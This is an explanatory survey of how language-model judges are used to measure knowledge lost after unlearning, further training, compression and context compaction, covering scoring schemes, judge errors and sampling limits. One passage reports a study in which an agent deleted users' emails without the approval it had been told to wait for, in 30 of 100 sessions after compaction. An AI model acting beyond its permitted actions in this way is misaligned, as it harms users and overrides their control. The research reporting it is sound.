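# Using language models to judge whether a model has lost knowledge: reliability, disagreement and bias

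## What lost knowledge is and why language models are used to grade it

Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and can then answer questions, write and work through tasks. Developers keep changing these models after their initial training. They train them further on new material, or make them forget private or dangerous facts. They also compress the weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. When a model works on one task for hours, the software around it condenses its notes. Any of these changes can destroy information the model still needs, so evaluators ask the changed model questions and check its answers. There are usually too many answers for people to read, so a second language model, called a judge, often grades them. In most cases the judge is also given a reference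 answer, which is the answer that counts as right.

### Loss as a comparison

A wrong answer does not by itself show a loss, because the model may never have known the right one. Lost knowledge is knowledge that a model could show before a change and cannot show after it, and finding it takes two rounds of the same questions. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, write the definition as a set of question numbers:

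I_loss = { i : Match(M₀(xᵢ), yᵢ) = 1 and Match(M_c(xᵢ), yᵢ) = 0 }

Here xᵢ is the i-th question and yᵢ its reference answer, M₀ is the original model and M_c the compressed one, and Match is 1 if the answer fits the reference and 0 otherwise. A question belongs to the set if the original model got it right and the compressed model got it wrong. Wu and colleagues use fixed rules for Match, such as checking whether the answer contains the reference string. A language model judge can replace these rules, but its mistakes can then wrongly put a question into the set or keep one out.

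The comparison has to go question by question because an average can hide losses. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly both before and after further training, it may still have lost twelve correct answers and gained twelve others. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore sort questions into four groups, and count only the last as forgetting: right both times, wrong both times, wrong then right, and right then wrong. They argue that facts do not substitute for one another, since knowing one American president does not help with a question about a different one. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports experiments in which between 6.1% and 16% of questions went from right to wrong after further training, although overall performance improved.

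The word "show" in the definition matters because, as Harmon and colleagues caution, a model may start to answer a question wrongly when the knowledge is still in its weights but the question no longer elicits it.

### Three settings

Unlearning means altering a trained model to remove specific knowledge, such as a person's private data. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) built a test of unlearning from little-known historical facts, such as who was executed first in the Salem Witch Trials (Bridget Bishop). The forget set has 100 questions about facts the model should lose, and the retain set has 500 questions about related facts it should keep. For example, the Challenger disaster is in the forget set, while Apollo 11 and the Sputnik programme are in the retain set.

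An evaluator needs both sets. A small Llama model from Meta started with 76.0% on the forget set and 60.1% on the retain set. Gradient ascent, a simple method that trains the model away from the right answers, brought the forget score down to zero and the retain score to zero as well, so it had wrecked the model along with the facts. JensUn, the method that Singh and colleagues propose, also reached zero on the forget set but kept 56.0% on the retain set. (The two scores are not directly comparable. On the forget set a fact counts as still known if any one of several phrasings draws it out, while the retain score is an average over phrasings.)

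Needed knowledge is the knowledge that a change was supposed to leave intact. In unlearning, the retain set is a sample of it. When a company trains a finished model further, for example on legal texts, it doesn't want to remove anything, so needed knowledge is nearly everything the model knew before. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters that was trained further on legal data. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test, rose by 0.4%, so a standard check would have found nothing wrong, but its score for multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%. *CapTrack* counts any harmful drift as forgetting, including changes of style, so its definition is broader than lost knowledge.

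Context compaction removes information from the text a model receives and leaves its weights unchanged. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and carries out the actions the model requests. Each call must include the agent's working record, but the model accepts only a limited amount of text. When the record grows too long, the agent replaces it with a shorter summary or selection. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) points out that whatever this step discards no longer reaches the model, even if the agent keeps the full record in storage.

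Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete from an inbox and told it not to act until the user approved. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the instruction. Compaction changed the model's context, not its weights. The missing text may not fully explain the deletions, because repeating the instruction after compaction only reduced the number to 13. Compaction can also lose facts. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) gives the example of a summary that keeps the general point that a cancer drug works against several related enzymes, but loses the measured values that distinguish those enzymes.

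Conversely, a model can lack knowledge in its weights and still use it when someone supplies it in the context. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found this in models they had trained on data filtered to remove texts related to biological threats.

It is hard to list the knowledge an agent will need after compaction, because nobody knows yet what it will have to do. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, tested shortened texts on questions asked after the compaction. On these questions, methods that pick sentences for the current question did not do detectably better than deleting sentences at random. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) measures success on whole tasks instead of single questions. On tasks that the agent reliably solved with its full context, its success rate after compaction was between 46.0% and 68.5%,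 depending on which model did the compacting.

### What the older measures miss

A multiple-choice test needs no judge, because a program can compare the chosen letter with the right one. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, use WMDP-Bio, a common four-option test of biology knowledge that serves as a proxy for knowledge relevant to weapons. The format's obvious weakness is that a model can guess correctly. A model that knows 60 of 100 answers and guesses the other 40 will get about 10 of those right and score about 70. If the model is then changed without affecting what it knows, and it guesses afresh, it will again score about 70. But on average 7.5 of the 10 lucky guesses will now be wrong, and a question-by-question comparison will count them as lost knowledge.

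With two options the problem is worse: two models that answer by coin flip would show 25% forgetting, as Harmon and colleagues calculate. They subtract an estimate of these chance losses,

F_chance = (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_after),

where a is the accuracy and k the number of options. For the model that scores 70 both times this comes to 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 questions in 100, less than half of the 7.5 false losses. The formula multiplies the lucky guesses by the error rate over all questions, whereas on the questions that the model has to guess it errs three times in four. So the correction helps, but it can leave a good deal of noise behind. Guessing can also make up most of a score to begin with. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) attributes only about a third of one model's accuracy on MMLU, a common four-option exam, to knowledge.

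Picking the right answer from a list is also easier than producing it. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to choose among the options without ever seeing the question. It reached 39% on MMLU, where chance gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance gives 10%. The options alone give away part of the answers, and a model that has lost a fact may still tick the right box. (Chandak and colleagues concede that a model which sees the question need not use such clues.)

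Singh and colleagues found that after unlearning by a method called GradDiff, the Llama model still scored 57.5% on MMLU, against 59.6% before, but its free-form answers had become much worse. Their win rate against the original model's answers was 0.22, where 0.5 would mean equal quality, largely because the model kept repeating single tokens (words or pieces of words). The MMLU score depends only on which option gets the highest probability, so it can stay high even when a model no longer writes usable sentences.

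Perplexity needs no questions at all. It measures how much a text surprises the model:

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(w_t | w_<t) )

T is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model assigned to each token given the ones before it. Lower perplexity is better. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) points out that gains on some tokens can cancel out losses on others, because the formula averages over all tokens. If the probability of one token falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and that of another rises from 0.25 to 0.5, perplexity stays the same, even if the first token was the name that answered the question.

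Perplexity is also not directly tied to whether answers are right. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compares compressed models on financial tasks. Models compressed with GPTQ had better perplexity than those compressed with AWQ, but did consistently worse on the numerical questions. Perplexity did rank the methods correctly on classification tasks, so it has some use as a quick check, but a single value cannot show which ability a model has lost. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that some generated texts had low perplexity but poor factual accuracy.

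Free answers avoid the trouble with options, because the model has to produce the fact itself. Someone or something must then compare the answer with the reference, and in unlearning tests this has usually been a count of shared words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its recall is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the reference. Singh and colleagues try it on a simple fact, with the six-word reference "The capital of France is Paris":

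| Answer | Words shared in order | ROUGE-L recall | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | "capital of France" (3) | 0.50 | yes |
| Of France, Paris is the capital | "is" (1) | 0.17 | yes |
| The capital of France is Marseille | "The capital of France is" (5) | 0.83 | no |

The false answer gets the highest score because it differs from the reference by only one word, even though that word makes it false. The 0.17 is low partly because the program treats "Of" and "of" as different words and doesn't match "France" when a comma is attached. A scorer that ignores capitals and commas would match "of France is" in the second answer and give it 0.5, still well below the false answer's 0.83.

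An evaluator who treats a low ROUGE-L score on the forget set as proof that the knowledge is gone would therefore pass a model that names Paris in an unusual word order and fail one that answers Marseille. Singh and colleagues add that ROUGE-L gives lower scores to valid answers that are more generic than the reference, and that current models often give such answers.

### From counting words to judging meaning

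A fixed rule is often enough to check numbers and formulas. Most other facts can be correctly worded in more ways than anyone can list in advance, so checking an answer takes a reader who understands it. Human readers are slow and expensive, so Chandak and colleagues use a language model as the judge. The tested model answers the question without being shown any options. The judge gets the question, the answer and a reference answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. This is usually easier than deciding whether an answer is true, because the judge can compare the two texts without knowing the fact. Chandak and colleagues think language models became good enough to do this only recently. Singh and colleagues replaced ROUGE with a language model judge for similar reasons, which changed the ranking of some unlearning methods.

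Studies of compaction often have the judge read the summary itself. Wang and colleagues ask a judge whether the summary keeps the meaning of the user's instruction, even if the wording changes, and *LANTERN* (2026) does the same for single facts. Thede and colleagues still score most of their measures mechanically, using judges for 14 of the 52.

A judge can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is marking a wrong answer as right, such as "Marseille" for the capital of France. A false rejection is marking a right answer as wrong, such as "Of France, Paris is the capital" because the wording is odd. An overall error rate doesn't distinguish between them, so a judge that passes every answer, and therefore makes only false acceptances, could have the same error rate as one that fails every answer.

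## How a judge grades an answer

A program first assembles the prompt, the text the judge receives, from the grading rules, the question, the tested model's answer and usually a reference answer. The judge replies with a label such as "yes" or "no". Another program extracts the label from the reply, and the evaluator combines the labels of many answers into a rate. A mistake at any of these steps, including those that don't involve the judge, can change the measured loss of knowledge.

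### From the question to the rate

The reference answer has to be right, because the judge treats it as true. If it is wrong, the judge will fail a model that gives the correct answer and pass one that repeats the mistake. Singh and colleagues checked the reference answers of their forget set by hand, using Wikipedia and other public sources. For the larger retain set, they had three language models check each question and answer, and discarded every pair that at least one model flagged as factually wrong. People reviewed only pairs with other problems, such as an ambiguous question. This saves a lot of work, but it may also discard true facts so obscure that one of the three models wrongly flags them.

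An answer can also be cut off before it reaches the judge. In the same tests, models could write at most 50 tokens because the reference answers are only a word or a short phrase. That is usually enough, but a model that writes a long preamble may reach the limit before it states the fact, and the judge will then mark the answer wrong even though the model could have given it.

Singh and colleagues instruct their judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to reply "yes" only if the answer contains all the information from the reference that the question asks for. Most of the prompt gives rules for special cases, which two careful people might decide differently. A last name must match exactly but a first name may be missing, so "Washington" is accepted as the first American president and "George" is not. The judge may also accept other date formats and converted units.

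Some of the rules conflict, though. In one place the prompt requires an answer to include all the relevant elements, and in another only the most important ones. It allows rounding if the result is still precise enough for the context, then gives an example that accepts "8 by 12 inches" for a sheet of paper measuring 8.27 by 11.69. Whether that is precise enough depends on what the number is for. When two instructions conflict, the evaluator can't tell from a "yes" which one the judge followed.

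A program then has to read the judge's label. On RWKU, a public unlearning test about famous people, the judge sometimes replied with something other than yes or no, and some calls to it failed. These problems affected an average of 1.2% of the retain items and 1.1% of the forget items across five models. Singh and colleagues dropped the affected items, 1.5% in all, from all their RWKU evaluations.

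Dropping an item for every model is fair because all models are still compared on the same questions. Dropping so few items also can't change the scores much. JensUn, for example, scored 6.1% on one of the two RWKU forget sets. If 1.5% of that set's questions had been dropped, the score on the full set would be between 6.0%, if the model got all the dropped questions wrong, and 7.5%, if it got them all right.

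Still, the failures don't look random. If about 1% of items had failed independently for each of five models, between 5% and 6% of items would have failed at least once. Only 1.5% did, so mostly the same items seem to have failed repeatedly, and the cause probably lies in the questions or reference answers. An evaluator should look at such items before dropping them, since they could all belong to one topic.

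Counting every reply other than "yes" as a "no" would be worse, because each failed call would be recorded as a forgotten fact on the forget set and a lost fact on the retain set. Grading several answers in one call, as Singh and colleagues did with five per prompt, adds another risk. If the judge skips an answer, a program that doesn't check for missing labels will attach the later ones to the wrong answers.

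The last step turns labels into a rate. On the forget set, where one successful phrasing is enough, Singh and colleagues use a worst-case score:

worst-case accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ Iᵢⱼ

N is the number of facts, and Iᵢⱼ is 1 if the judge accepts the answer to the j-th phrasing of question i and 0 otherwise. If a model gets a fact right in one of seven phrasings, the fact counts fully in this score but only as one seventh in the average used for the retain set.

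Compared with asking each question once, worst-case scoring raised the forget score of the original Llama model by 31 points and that of one unlearned model by 43 points. Adding phrasings can raise the score but never lower it, so an unlearned model can pass a test with nine paraphrases per question more easily than one with fifteen. Worst-case scoring is also sensitive to the judge's errors, because wrongly accepting the answer to a single phrasing is enough to mark a forgotten fact as known.

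### What a label can express

A yes-or-no grade is easy to read and count, but the evaluator must decide in advance how to grade muddled answers. Singh and colleagues favour detecting knowledge, so the judge should accept an answer that contains both the fact and its denial. Their example is an answer that claims Germany never had a female chancellor and then adds that Angela Merkel was the first. A refusal that reveals the key name also counts as correct.

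Giving full marks to an answer that contradicts itself makes sense on a forget set, where the evaluator wants a strict test of whether any knowledge is left. But the same judge also grades the retain set, where this rule is lenient about damage. A model that contradicts itself about Apollo 11 has arguably been damaged, yet it gets full marks. An evaluator who cares about needed knowledge may want a second prompt for the retain set that rejects contradictions.

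Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, use finer labels. They study whether a model that has unlearned a fact in one language still reveals it in another, across 174 combinations of language and script. For all 174, they compute the probability the model assigns to the reference answer, without using a judge. They use a judge, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, to grade free-form answers in smaller sets of six languages.

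The reference answer is split into atomic facts (single claims, such as a name or a birthplace). The judge gets the question, the reference answer, the model's answer and the expected language, along with definitions, decision rules and a few graded examples. It then labels each atomic fact as not disclosed, partly disclosed or fully disclosed. Two separate flags mark gibberish and answers in the wrong language.

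Skow and colleagues compute two rates from these labels. Full leakage is the share of answers that fully disclose every atomic fact, and any disclosure is the share that disclose at least part of one fact. In one set of unlearned models from the Tiny Aya family, full leakage was 29.35% and any disclosure was 52.28%. Someone who reads only the full leakage rate will think that unlearning worked on about seven in ten answers, when fewer than half disclosed nothing.

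The separate flags matter because unlearning can reduce leakage by breaking the model. In one experiment, Skow and colleagues gave some training languages more weight than others. Full leakage in a Llama model fell from 31.76% to 26.33%, but the share of gibberish rose from 5.69% to 18.48%, which a yes/no judge would not have recorded.

The two schemes also treat garbled answers differently. Suppose a damaged model answers the question about the first Salem execution with "Bishop Bishop Bishop Bishop". Singh and colleagues tell their judge to reply "no" to gibberish and random repetition, so this answer would probably count as forgotten. Skow and colleagues count disclosure even when the judge has flagged the answer, so it would count as both gibberish and a leak. The second treatment is safer for a private name, because anyone who reads the answer can still see the name.

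Reasoning models need another kind of label. They write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before their final answer, and the trace can contain information that the answer leaves out. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) shows such a trace about an invented author whom the model should have forgotten. The final answer refers only vaguely to a wish to raise awareness about health, but the trace includes her nationality and the title of one of her books.

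Maccoby and Wang have a judge score each trace between 0 and 1, using a prompt from R-TOFU, an earlier test of unlearning in reasoning models. A higher score means that less has leaked, unlike the forget score of Singh and colleagues, where lower is better. The scale can reflect how much a long trace leaks, but the average is hard to interpret. An average of 0.5 could mean that every trace leaked about half of the information, or that half of the traces leaked everything and the others nothing.

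For final answers, the judge only decides between leak and non-leak. Maccoby and Wang then have it sort the non-leaks into hallucinations, where the model invented something; refusals, where it coherently said that it doesn't know; and collapses, where it produced an incoherent stream of tokens. An unlearning method called R²MU had perfect scores for forgetting in final answers and nearly perfect ones for traces. The second round showed that between 95% and 100% of its responses were collapses, so the model avoided leaks because it no longer wrote readable text.

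These refusal rates are calculated only over the responses that avoided a leak. Preference optimisation, which trains the model towards answering "I don't know", reached a refusal rate of 0.741 on the smallest forget set, which has 40 questions. The model avoided a leak on 27 of them and refused on 20 of those 27, so it refused on half of all the questions.

### Giving the judge smaller decisions

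An overall mark for "quality" leaves the judge to decide what matters and how much. In CapTrack, Thede and colleagues avoid this by giving the judge narrower tasks. They split reasoning quality into narrowly defined criteria. To measure whether an answer covers what it should and whether it goes too far, they have the judge check whether it includes specific statements. If an answer should contain eight statements and the judge finds six, coverage is 75%, and a person who doubts the result can check the two marked as missing.

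The piece of text a judge decides on can also be too small. "She was the first" leaks nothing on its own, but it leaks a good deal after a sentence about Bridget Bishop. Maccoby and Wang ran into this problem when they trained a small classifier to spot leaking sentences in reasoning traces. They give the classifier the question and up to two preceding sentences along with each sentence it classifies, so that it can resolve pronouns. A judge that checks single statements needs the same kind of context.

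CapTrack also fixes how scores turn into findings. Thede and colleagues report each result relative to the original model:

relative change = (score after − score before) / score before

They then sort the changes into bands. A drop of less than 1% counts as no forgetting, and limits at 5%, 10% and 20% separate minor, moderate, major and catastrophic forgetting. Comparing a model with its own earlier score makes the result less dependent on how strict the judge is. If a lenient judge scores a model at 60 before training and 51 after, and a strict judge scores it at 40 and 34, both find a drop of 15%, which counts as major. The comparison only works if each judge is equally strict with both versions of the model. If training makes the answers shorter and the judge gives short answers lower scores, part of the measured drop will come from the judge.

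It therefore helps if the judge isn't told which model wrote an answer. Skow and colleagues list no model name among their judge's inputs. When Singh and colleagues have a judge compare the answers of an original and an unlearned model, they call the models "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2". However, their yes/no prompt tells the judge that the test is about unlearning, which could bias it toward finding traces of the fact or toward finding none.

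Even with names removed, a repeated phrase could reveal to a judge what kind of model it is grading. For example, JensUn trains a model to reply "No idea" to questions from the forget set.

### One answer under each scheme

An invented example shows how much the label matters. Suppose the question is who was the first person executed in the Salem Witch Trials, and on what date. The reference answer is "Bridget Bishop, on 10 June 1692". An unlearned model replies, "I can't say for certain. It may have been Bridget Bishop, in September 1692." The name and year are right, the month is wrong, the day is missing, and the model hedges. The verdicts below are inferred from the published rules, not taken from real judges.

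| Scheme | Likely verdict | Consequence on a forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no (Singh and colleagues) | No, since the date is wrong | Counts as forgotten |
| Atomic facts (Skow and colleagues) | Name full, date partial, no flags | Counts under any disclosure, but not under full leakage |
| Leak or non-leak (Maccoby and Wang) | Leak, because of the name | Counts as not forgotten |
| Score from 0 to 1, if the text stood in a reasoning trace (Maccoby and Wang) | Somewhere in the middle | Counts as partly forgotten |
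| Statement checks (Thede and colleagues) | Name included, date missing | Coverage of 50% |

Two judges following the same instructions could disagree about the "no" in the first row. The prompt requires an answer to include every number in the reference, and this one clearly doesn't. But Singh and colleagues explain that a refusal that leaks a key name counts as correct, and this answer is close to that kind of refusal.

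The hedge hardly affects the grade in most of these schemes. It could matter in Maccoby and Wang's scheme if the judge doesn't count a partial answer as a leak. The categories are mutually exclusive, so the judge would then have to choose between refusal, because the answer expresses uncertainty, and hallucination, because it includes a made-up month. Thede and colleagues measure hedging as a matter of style, separately from what the model knows.

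Suppose the original model had given both the name and the date. A yes/no judge would record the whole item as lost, while labels for each fact would show that the model kept the name and lost most of the date. If the question came from the retain set, the yes/no verdict would exaggerate the damage. The simplest remedy is to ask for one fact at a time. Singh and colleagues mostly do this in their test, where a typical question asks for a single name, date or place, which makes a half-right answer much less likely.

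### Grading without a reference answer

Without a reference answer, the judge has to check the answer against its own knowledge, so its verdict depends on that knowledge as well as the tested model's. A judge that hasn't learned who was executed first in Salem may accept any plausible name from the period, or reject the right one as unfamiliar.

Unlearning tests make this especially hard because they often use facts that few models have learned well. Before any unlearning, Singh and colleagues measured the probability that their small Llama model assigned to the right answers. The average log-probability per token was −1.78 for their historical questions and −0.52 for questions about celebrities, which correspond to typical per-token probabilities of about 17% and 59%. A judge is usually a larger model with more knowledge, but it is also most likely to have gaps on obscure facts.

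For some tests, no outside judge could know the answer. Skow and colleagues take many of their questions from TOFU, a test based on biographies of fictional authors. The evaluator trains a model on these biographies, then tries to make it forget them. One question is what the parents of an author called Hina Ameen do for a living. A judge that hasn't seen the biography can't tell the right answer from a fluent wrong one, because they are equally plausible.

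Without a reference answer, a judge can still recognise a refusal, a collapse or an answer in the wrong language, because these are visible in the text. But it can't reliably recognise a hallucination, which Maccoby and Wang define as fabricated content that doesn't match the truth.

Singh and colleagues do use a judge without a reference answer, but for a different purpose. To find out whether an unlearned model is still useful in general, they give the judge an everyday request and two responses, one from the original model and one from the unlearned model. The judge scores each from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The response with the higher score wins, and the unlearned model's win rate is

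win rate = (wins + ½ ties) / (wins + losses + ties).

One request was to summarise the film *The Shining* in a single snarky sentence. The original model's response scored 9. A model unlearned with a method called SimNPO wrote that a man becomes caretaker of an isolated hotel and slowly loses his mind, which scored 5 because it wasn't snarky. One other model scored 7 because it used two sentences, and another scored 1 because it only repeated the title.

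The first two models evidently retained knowledge of the plot, but lost points for style and for not following an instruction. Each of the three responses counts as one loss in the win rate, because the formula doesn't account for the size of the difference. A low win rate can therefore show that a model has become less useful, but not whether it has lost any facts or which ones.

If no reference answer exists, an evaluator could use the original model's answer instead. The judge would again only have to compare two texts, but the result would show whether the answer has changed, not whether the original answer was right. The evaluator could therefore mistake a corrected error for lost knowledge and a repeated error for retained knowledge.

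## When a wrong answer shows that knowledge is lost

Even when a judge correctly marks an answer wrong, the evaluator may be mistaken to conclude that the model has lost the knowledge. The model may never have learned the fact. It may still have the knowledge but refuse to give the answer, or it may be too damaged to write a readable answer about anything. It might have answered correctly if the question had been worded differently, or the evaluator may have asked about too few facts. The knowledge may also be suppressed, which means that it is still in the weights and can come back after a little further training. Each of these explanations needs a separate check.

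### The model never knew the fact

Comparing each answer with the original model's answer to the same question rules out mistaking errors the original model already made for lost knowledge. This matters because, in the tests by Singh and colleagues, about four in ten of the original Llama model's answers on the retain set were wrong.

Some evaluators filter the facts in advance. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, chose 200 facts for each model from YAGO3-10, a database of over a million facts built from Wikipedia and similar sources. They asked the model whether each fact was true, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as possible replies, and selected facts that it affirmed with enough confidence. They measure confidence by the entropy of the three probabilities:

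H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one reply, and about 1.58 if it divides the probability evenly among the three possible replies. Wei and colleagues set the limit for their probes at 1, which is generous because a model that gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each has an entropy of exactly 1, and a small, unrelated change could make it answer "no".

The probabilities also need checking. Before correction, the Llama model was far less confident than it should have been, so its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 0.475 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wei and colleagues rescaled the probabilities with a single adjustable number, which reduced the gap to 0.031. Without this step, a confidence filter would have thrown out many facts that the model knew.

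### Choosing a fair retain set

A wrong answer on the retain set can also be the result the evaluator wanted. Suppose a model has to forget the Challenger disaster, and the retain set includes the question of how many years later the space shuttle Columbia broke up. Columbia isn't in the forget set, but the answer (17) depends on the year of the Challenger disaster, so a model that has forgotten that year should get the question wrong.

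Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, therefore require that no item in the retain set depend on information that was to be removed. They stress that examining the model afterwards cannot reveal a violation, so whoever builds the test has to compare each item with the deletion request.

Their second requirement is that the original model score far enough above chance to leave room for a drop. They give figures for retained questions on biology and computer security, topics close to the weapons-related material of the WMDP test. Guessing gives 25% on these four-option questions. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 77.5% on the biology questions, and a smaller model called Zephyr scored 52.5%. If both models lost everything they knew, Llama's score would fall by 52.5 points and Zephyr's by only 27.5. If both lost a fifth of what they knew, the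 drops would be 10.5 and 5.5 points, and Zephyr would seem to have lost about half as much as Llama.

A retain set should also be close enough to the forget set to reveal unintended loss of related knowledge. Ataee and Triantafillou split retained material into an adjacent part from the same field and a generic part taken from Wikipedia. They compare these parts and the forget set using sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. For WMDP, the similarity was 0.101 between the forget set and the adjacent part, and 0.008 between the adjacent and generic parts. They also examine whether the forget set and the adjacent part depend on the same weights in the original model. They use this only as a diagnostic, since a good retain set may show little overlap in a particular model.

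Unlearning methods often train on retain questions to protect that knowledge, but the model may keep those particular answers and lose the rest of the topic. To check for this, Singh and colleagues train on 400 of their 500 retain questions and use the other 100, which cover different events, for the main test. For example, Apollo 11 is in the training set, while Apollo 17 and the Mir space station are in the test set.

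### Refusals and damaged output

A refusal does not show whether the model knows the answer. Evaluators can rephrase the question and check whether the model also refuses questions outside the forget set. Singh and colleagues did both with JensUn, which teaches a model to reply "No idea". They asked the 400 retain questions in ten phrasings each. Of the 4,000 answers, 3.4% looked like refusals and another 0.8% only repeated words from a refusal.

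Refusals made up 0.5% of answers about space missions but 9.0% of answers on subjects close to the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Iceland and Britain. For 88.2% of the questions, no phrasing produced a refusal. If a model refuses a question about Icelandic fishing in one phrasing and answers it correctly in another, it still has the knowledge. An evaluator who uses only the first phrasing will wrongly record that knowledge as lost.

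If a model can no longer write, its wrong answers don't show whether it has lost the facts. This damage shows up even in tasks unrelated to those facts. Singh and colleagues measure the variety of short word sequences in a model's general answers, with higher scores for more variety. The original model scored 637. After unlearning, it scored 625 with JensUn, 101 with SimNPO and 0 with gradient ascent.

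Damage can also be confined to one subject. Ataee and Triantafillou tested a Llama model after unlearning with RMU, a method that alters the model's internal representations. Its perplexity was unchanged on general text, about 100 times higher on adjacent texts and about 10,000 times higher on the forget texts. A general writing test would not have detected this, so the evaluator should check fluency on the subject of the questions.

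Fixed reply options make these cases easier to separate. Wei and colleagues record how a model's replies about neighbouring facts change, and add a category for replies other than "yes", "no" or "unknown". A change from "yes" to "unknown" suggests caution or uncertainty, while a change to "no" suggests that the model now treats the fact as false. When unlearning had changed more than half of the replies, the models sometimes gave none of the three options, which suggests damage.

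### Asking the same question in many ways

A single question can miss a fact that the model is able to give. Worst-case scoring added 31 points for the original Llama model, which means that single questions had missed about four in ten of the 76 facts the model could produce.

Singh and colleagues have three small language models each write five paraphrases of a question. The tested model answers each of the 15 paraphrases twice, once with the paraphrase alone and once after three randomly chosen questions and answers from the retain set, which encourage it to answer. A fact counts as forgotten only if the judge rejects all 30 responses.

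RMU had the largest difference from single questions, at 43 points. In that experiment, Singh and colleagues had trained the models on only one phrasing of each question, so unlearning may have worked mainly for that wording. After a longer training run with five paraphrases per question, RMU's worst-case score was 12%. The effect also appeared on RWKU, the test about famous people, where nine paraphrases raised the score on direct questions by 17 points for the original model and by 6 to 28 points for the unlearned ones.

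Singh and colleagues also tried rewriting the questions as fill-in-the-blank sentences and giving the first letters of the answer as a hint, but this added very little. The original model stayed at 76%, and only one unlearned model improved, from 3% to 4%. Thirty responses therefore seem to reveal most of what prompts of this sort can draw out.

Worst-case scoring doesn't work for questions that are easy to guess. Some questions in TOFU, the test about fictional authors, only need a yes or no. A model that guesses at random each time has a 1 − 0.5¹⁵ chance, or more than 99.99%, of getting at least one of 15 phrasings right. This is one reason Singh and colleagues ask for names, dates and places.

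### How false acceptances add up

The judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way as lucky guesses. Suppose a model has lost a fact and all k of its responses are wrong. The judge accepts a wrong response with probability a, so it correctly rejects one with probability 1 − a. If its errors are independent, it rejects all k responses with probability (1 − a)ᵏ. The chance that it accepts at least one, and so counts the lost fact as known, is

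P = 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ.

| False acceptance rate a | 1 response | 15 responses | 30 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.2% | 14.0% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 14.0% | 26.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 53.7% | 78.5% |

If a judge accepts 1% of wrong answers and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one of 30 wrong responses for about 26% of forgotten facts, so it will report those facts as still known. The errors are probably not fully independent, because the judge sees similar answers to similar questions. If it always made the same mistake on all 30 responses about a fact or on none of them, it would report only 1% of forgotten facts as known. The real figure should be between 1% and 26%.

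False rejections do much less harm in worst-case scoring, because a known fact disappears from the score only if the judge rejects every right answer. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of right answers and the model gives three of them, the chance of losing all three is 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000. Worst-case scoring therefore tends to overestimate what the model knows. That suits a privacy test, but it would hide damage on a retain set.

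Yet JensUn scored 0%. The judge graded 3,000 responses, 30 for each of 100 facts, and falsely accepted none. A false-acceptance rate of 1% would have produced about 30. The judge probably made no such errors because a plain refusal is easy to grade, since "No idea" looks nothing like "Bridget Bishop". Human checkers also largely agreed with this judge's verdicts. Gradient ascent's 0% has a similar explanation, since repeated fragments of text don't look like an answer either.

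The false acceptance rate thus depends on the answers as well as the judge. Wrong answers are harder to grade when a model still writes fluently and names the wrong person, or gives 72 seconds instead of 73 for the Challenger's flight. A false acceptance rate of 0.43% on such answers would give a model that had forgotten everything a worst-case score of 12%. Nothing suggests that this explains RMU's 12%, and a person could check by reading the accepted answers for those twelve facts. But two unlearning methods could score differently partly because one method's wrong answers are easier to grade.

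### What twenty questions can show

The evaluator can also happen to choose facts that give a misleading result. *Facts as First Class Objects* reports a compaction test with 2,000 invented pharmacology facts. Each gives a measured value for a compound and a target, for example that compound DRG-0042 binds to target TGT-017 with an affinity of 47.3 nM. The experimenters had Anthropic's Claude condense the list from 111,000 characters to about 3,000, then asked about 20 randomly chosen facts. The model answered 40% correctly, replied that it didn't have the information for the other 60%, and gave no wrong answers.

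The design excludes most rival explanations. The model can't have learned invented facts in training, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly in a separate test that gave it 2,000 facts in full. Compaction doesn't change the weights, so it can't have damaged the model or suppressed anything stored in them. One can check whether the model was merely being cautious by looking for the missing number in the summary.

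The sample is very small, though. The 40% figure comes from 8 facts out of 20, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 61%, so the summary may have kept anything from about 440 to 1,230 of the 2,000 facts. The absence of wrong answers is even weaker evidence. If the model invented an answer for one lost fact in five, there would still be a 7% chance of seeing no invented answers among the 12 lost facts queried. Estimating the loss to within five percentage points would require more than 300 questions, but that takes little effort when a program can check the numerical answers.

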